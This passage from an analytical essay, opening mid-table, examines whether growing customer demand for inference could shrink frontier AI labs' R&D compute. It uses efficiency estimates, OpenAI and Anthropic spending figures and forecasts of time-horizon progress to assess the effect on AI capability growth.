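|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 2× | nothing left | 0% | – | – |
| 2.5× | 3× | grows 1.7× | 33% | falls 17% | 11% |
| 3.4× | 2× | grows 1.8× | 26% | nothing left | 0% |
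| 3.4× | 3× | grows 3.5× | 51% | grows 3.5× | 52% |
| 4× | 2× | grows 3.0× | 38% | grows 2.3× | 22% |
| 4× | 3× | grows 4.7× | 58% | grows 4.5× | 65% |

OpenAI managed fourfold compute growth in 2024 and 2025. That pace may well continue through 2026, since outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI expect OpenAI and Anthropic to each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. But if efficiency only doubles, even fourfold growth would just delay the decline in R&D compute, which would fall by more than half in the third year.

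The lowest growth rate in the table comes from chip sales. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, the total computing power of the world's AI chips will eventually grow at about the same rate, and so will the computing power of any lab that has stopped gaining share. Efficiency would then have to quadruple every year to keep the split between training and inference steady.

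### When demand exceeds the fleet

A lab with 11.6 units of compute can't give its customers 12.5, so the zeros in the table will never occur. They mark the point where the lab can no longer meet all demand at current prices. If it keeps half its compute for R&D, it can meet only 46% of demand and has to raise prices, limit use, or both. If use is inversely proportional to price, prices would have to rise about 2.2-fold.

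As use falls and everyday users move to smaller models, i falls too. Epoch AI expects the largest models to go mainly to work that justifies a high price per token, such as coding. Everyday users might not notice much difference, because small models match the large models of about a year earlier.

Efficiency can also increase demand. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that the cost of compute is falling quickly but use is growing even faster, so total spending keeps rising. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. Suppose token use would grow fivefold at constant prices, the lab turns every efficiency gain into a price cut, and use rises in proportion as prices fall. Doubling efficiency then makes token use grow tenfold, and tripling it makes use grow fifteenfold. In both cases inference compute grows fivefold (i = 5), so the extra efficiency saves no compute for research. The lab can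 prevent this by keeping some of the gain as profit.

The growth rates also depend on research. Better models attract much of the new use, and engineers need compute to find more efficient ways to serve it. If a lab moved chips from research to inference, its efficiency gains would slow, which would raise i and worsen the squeeze on research compute. Its customers might also leave for better models, which would lower i.

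### Measured gains in efficiency

Improvements in hardware alone come close to the doubling case. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares two measures of the world's AI chips. Their speed at 8-bit calculations grew 2.6-fold, while the amount of agent work they could serve grew 4.6-fold. The chips could therefore serve about 1.8 times as much agent work per unit of compute. The second measure uses an index that Li (2026) introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* to account for memory and the links between chips.

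Combining that 1.8 with the 3.4-fold growth in supply would probably count some improvements twice, because Epoch AI got the 3.4 by calculating how many tokens the chips could produce. Li's two figures are safer to use together. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year and starts out evenly split between R&D and serving, software would have to make serving another 1.35 times as efficient each year to keep R&D compute from shrinking, and 2.2 times to keep the split even.

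Software gains on that scale are plausible, but they come in steps. Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding multiplies a rack's total output by 1.6 to 2. Most large providers probably use it already, so they can't gain from it again. In one model generation, DeepSeek cut the operations per token 3.7-fold at a million tokens of context, though the gain is smaller with short contexts.

Anthropic's accounts suggest faster improvement than either case. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, its revenue grew 14-fold and the cost of serving customers grew 2.35-fold, so each dollar spent on serving brought in about six times as much revenue. If the average price of its tokens stayed the same, each dollar also produced about six times as many tokens. Cheaper computing power explains part of that increase. Epoch AI estimates that chips become about 30% more cost-effective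 each year, which leaves a factor of about 4.6 from other sources. But the average token price may have risen if customers moved to more expensive models, in which case efficiency improved by less.

The largest published figures for the fall in inference costs come from Epoch AI, which finds that the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Those figures include savings from switching to smaller models that do the same job. They would apply to a lab whose customers were satisfied with last year's quality, but most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers seem to want the newest models for at least some of their work.

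These measurements favor the tripling case, at least up to the middle of 2026. Hardware provides a factor of 1.8, so software only has to provide another factor of 1.7 to reach three. The tenfold growth in tokens is weaker evidence, since small models may account for much of it.

The labs' own spending can replace both estimates because it gives i directly, in money. Anthropic's serving cost grew 2.35-fold in that year. Its compute bill grew 3.9-fold, and serving made up 44% of it at the start, so the limit was about 7.5. OpenAI came closer to its limit in 2025, when its serving cost rose about 4.4-fold against a limit of between six and seven. R&D's share of its compute fell, but its R&D compute still grew. By then the split between serving and R&D was even, so the same growth rates would have made its R&D compute shrink the following year.

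### What forecasters expect

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion in 2026, only about three times what it spent in 2025. If serving costs rose another 4.4-fold, they would reach about $36 billion and leave $14 billion for R&D, compared with about $8 billion in 2025. R&D's share of spending would fall to 28%, but its budget would grow by three quarters. OpenAI hasn't published how it plans to divide the money between serving and R&D.

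Market researchers publish splits between training and inference, but for the whole industry. Futurum (2026) expects inference to account for 71.7% of spending on what it calls AI platforms infrastructure by 2030, up from 26.1% in 2022. It has inference overtaking training in 2024, nine years earlier than ABI Research does. Training's share falls in Futurum's forecast, but spending on it still rises, from $16.3 billion to $42.2 billion. Futurum's category must also leave out much of what frontier labs do, since OpenAI's R&D compute alone cost about half of that $16.3 billion in 2025.

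Epoch AI's projections cover the total supply of compute. *AI in 2030* assumes that current trends continue to the end of the decade and estimates the investment, data, hardware and energy this would require, for training and inference together. Epoch's analysis of a compute crunch extends the 3.4-fold growth in serving capacity to 2032. Neither growth rate is enough to predict how many chips a researcher at OpenAI will get, because a lab's share of the total can change and each lab decides how to divide its share between training and inference.

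Slowed growth is harder to find in forecasts, because predicting it requires guessing what labs would have done with fewer customers. OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025, comes closest. It implies that OpenAI's compute will keep growing at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. But the projection doesn't attribute the slowdown to customers, and a lab can also slow down because it runs out of money or electricity.

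A general slowdown would still make displacement more likely, because it lowers the limit on i. Anthropic's existing contracts would at most double its annual spending after September 2027. If its compute only doubled and serving still took 27%, as in the first half of 2026, the limit would be 4.7. If serving took half, the limit would be 3. Serving growth that wouldn't reduce R&D compute in a year when total compute quadrupled could then reduce it, unless Anthropic signed new contracts or raised its prices.

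R&D compute does not fall at a frontier lab in any of these forecasts, and Dylan Patel predicts that labs will shift chips towards research.

### How progress depends on R&D compute

If serving customers slowed the growth of R&D compute, AI would probably improve more slowly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate the slowdown in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure progress by time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An AI agent's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

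They assume that time horizon depends on training compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the training algorithms, A. Better algorithms come from experiments, which use compute E. After some months of steady growth, the two are related by:

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

λ measures how much extra experiments speed up discovery, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. An earlier estimate puts λ ÷ β at about 0.95 for OpenAI. If training and experiments keep the same shares of R&D compute, the growth rate of time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of that compute. Halving the growth rate of compute, from fourfold a year to twofold, also halves the growth rate of time horizon.

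OpenAI's R&D compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate up to 2025, so the result is easy to apply to the scenarios. If efficiency triples and R&D compute grows 3.5-fold, time horizon doubles about every seven months, as it did before. If efficiency only doubles, R&D compute grows 1.8-fold in the first year, and the doubling time rises to about 14 months.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, developers used the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, so each tenfold increase in training compute should multiply time horizon by a constant factor, whatever the model's size. A straight line on logarithmic scales fitted the data well, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks. However, the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest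 models, and two families are weak evidence that the same relationship holds for frontier models.

They then applied the result to OpenAI's own spending projection. An AI agent that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests. Distant milestones are delayed most because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow years. If the leveling-off in the test data is real, the delays would be longer, with a week-long time horizon arriving seven years late instead of two.

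The forecast assumes that researchers' time doesn't limit progress. When Whitfill and colleagues accounted for staff numbers, which have grown 1.6-fold a year at OpenAI, halving compute growth reduced time horizon growth by about 45%. The formula also doesn't work for an absolute decline, because a fall in E would imply that algorithms got worse. A lab whose R&D compute shrank would keep its methods and continue to improve them, but more slowly.

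### Progress without larger training runs

Anthropic's recent models suggest that capabilities can advance quickly without huge training runs. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high.

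That is far below the trend in outside estimates. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, as the largest known run. If training runs grew at that rate for a year after Grok 4's release in July 2025, they would reach 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, at least 25 times the compute used to train most of those Claude models. Customer demand can't explain the gap, since Anthropic was putting a growing share of its compute into R&D at the time.

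A training run of 10²⁶ operations is also cheap by Anthropic's standards. It would cost about $225 million on H800 chips running at a quarter of their peak speed and priced at $2 an hour. Reinforcement learning leaves chips idle more of the time, which could make the run several times more expensive. But Anthropic spent up to $6.5 billion on R&D compute in the first half of 2026, enough for nearly thirty such runs at the lower price. It could still afford a final run of this size unless serving customers took up almost all of that compute.

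OpenAI's figures also show rapid progress, though its cause is disputed. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well the company's models predict text before any reinforcement learning. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes the results for 13 models, which OpenAI had tested on its own code. Perplexity fell by 2% a year until February 2026 and by 14% a year after that, about seven times as fast (its logarithm fell by 0.022 a year, then by 0.156). Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown.

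If better algorithms caused the acceleration, a lab could lose some compute to customers and still progress faster than before. A LessWrong commenter in *gw's Shortform* (2026) explains the acceleration differently, saying that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied all its research from that period to a model at once, in about March 2026. By then, the commenter says, OpenAI also had far more chips than its earlier pretraining runs had used, so it could increase the size of its runs several times in quick succession. In this explanation, the jump depended on R&D compute that OpenAI had accumulated while serving about a billion people. OpenAI's use of GPT-4o as the base for so many later models is consistent with this, but the perplexity data can't show whether the jump came from better methods or larger runs.

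Broader measures of capability haven't accelerated in the same way. Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis from METR's researchers about why. They suggest that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer, so a model that predicts text much better may not score much better on tests.

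Perplexity also doesn't capture what models learn from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A lab can therefore make a much better model without a larger pretraining run, though it still needs compute for reinforcement learning rollouts.

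### Experiments need chips too

Algorithmic progress can make up for lost compute only if researchers can make that progress with fewer chips. Kaplan, who gives algorithms most of the credit, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Many ideas fail, and some that work in small models stop working in large ones, so researchers have to test them at several sizes. In Whitfill and colleagues' theory, all algorithmic progress comes from compute spent on experiments. A lab that cut its experiments to serve customers would lose the algorithmic gains that let it keep its final training runs small.

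The theory also suggests that labs would cut experiments first. If final runs take a tenth of R&D compute, halving them frees only 5% of it, while halving experiments frees 45%. With λ ÷ β at 0.95, the two cuts would do almost the same damage in the long run, but the damage from fewer experiments would take longer to appear. A manager who needed chips for customers this quarter would be strongly tempted to cut experiments. But by the same formula, a lab should spend about as much on final runs as on experiments, and the labs with published figures spend several times more on experiments. They may know that experiments are worth more than the formula implies.

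AI agents could reduce the need for experiments by choosing them better. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study of time horizons, expected that limits on compute would slow progress somewhat and that more investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss. It also expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours. Whitfill and colleagues leave out the possibility that such automation could keep accelerating progress without more compute. If it did, the delays they forecast would be too long.

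But the agents need chips too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. That pace can't last long, since it would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year. While it lasts, researchers' demand for inference is growing far faster than the world's token use, which Epoch AI estimates is growing tenfold a year.
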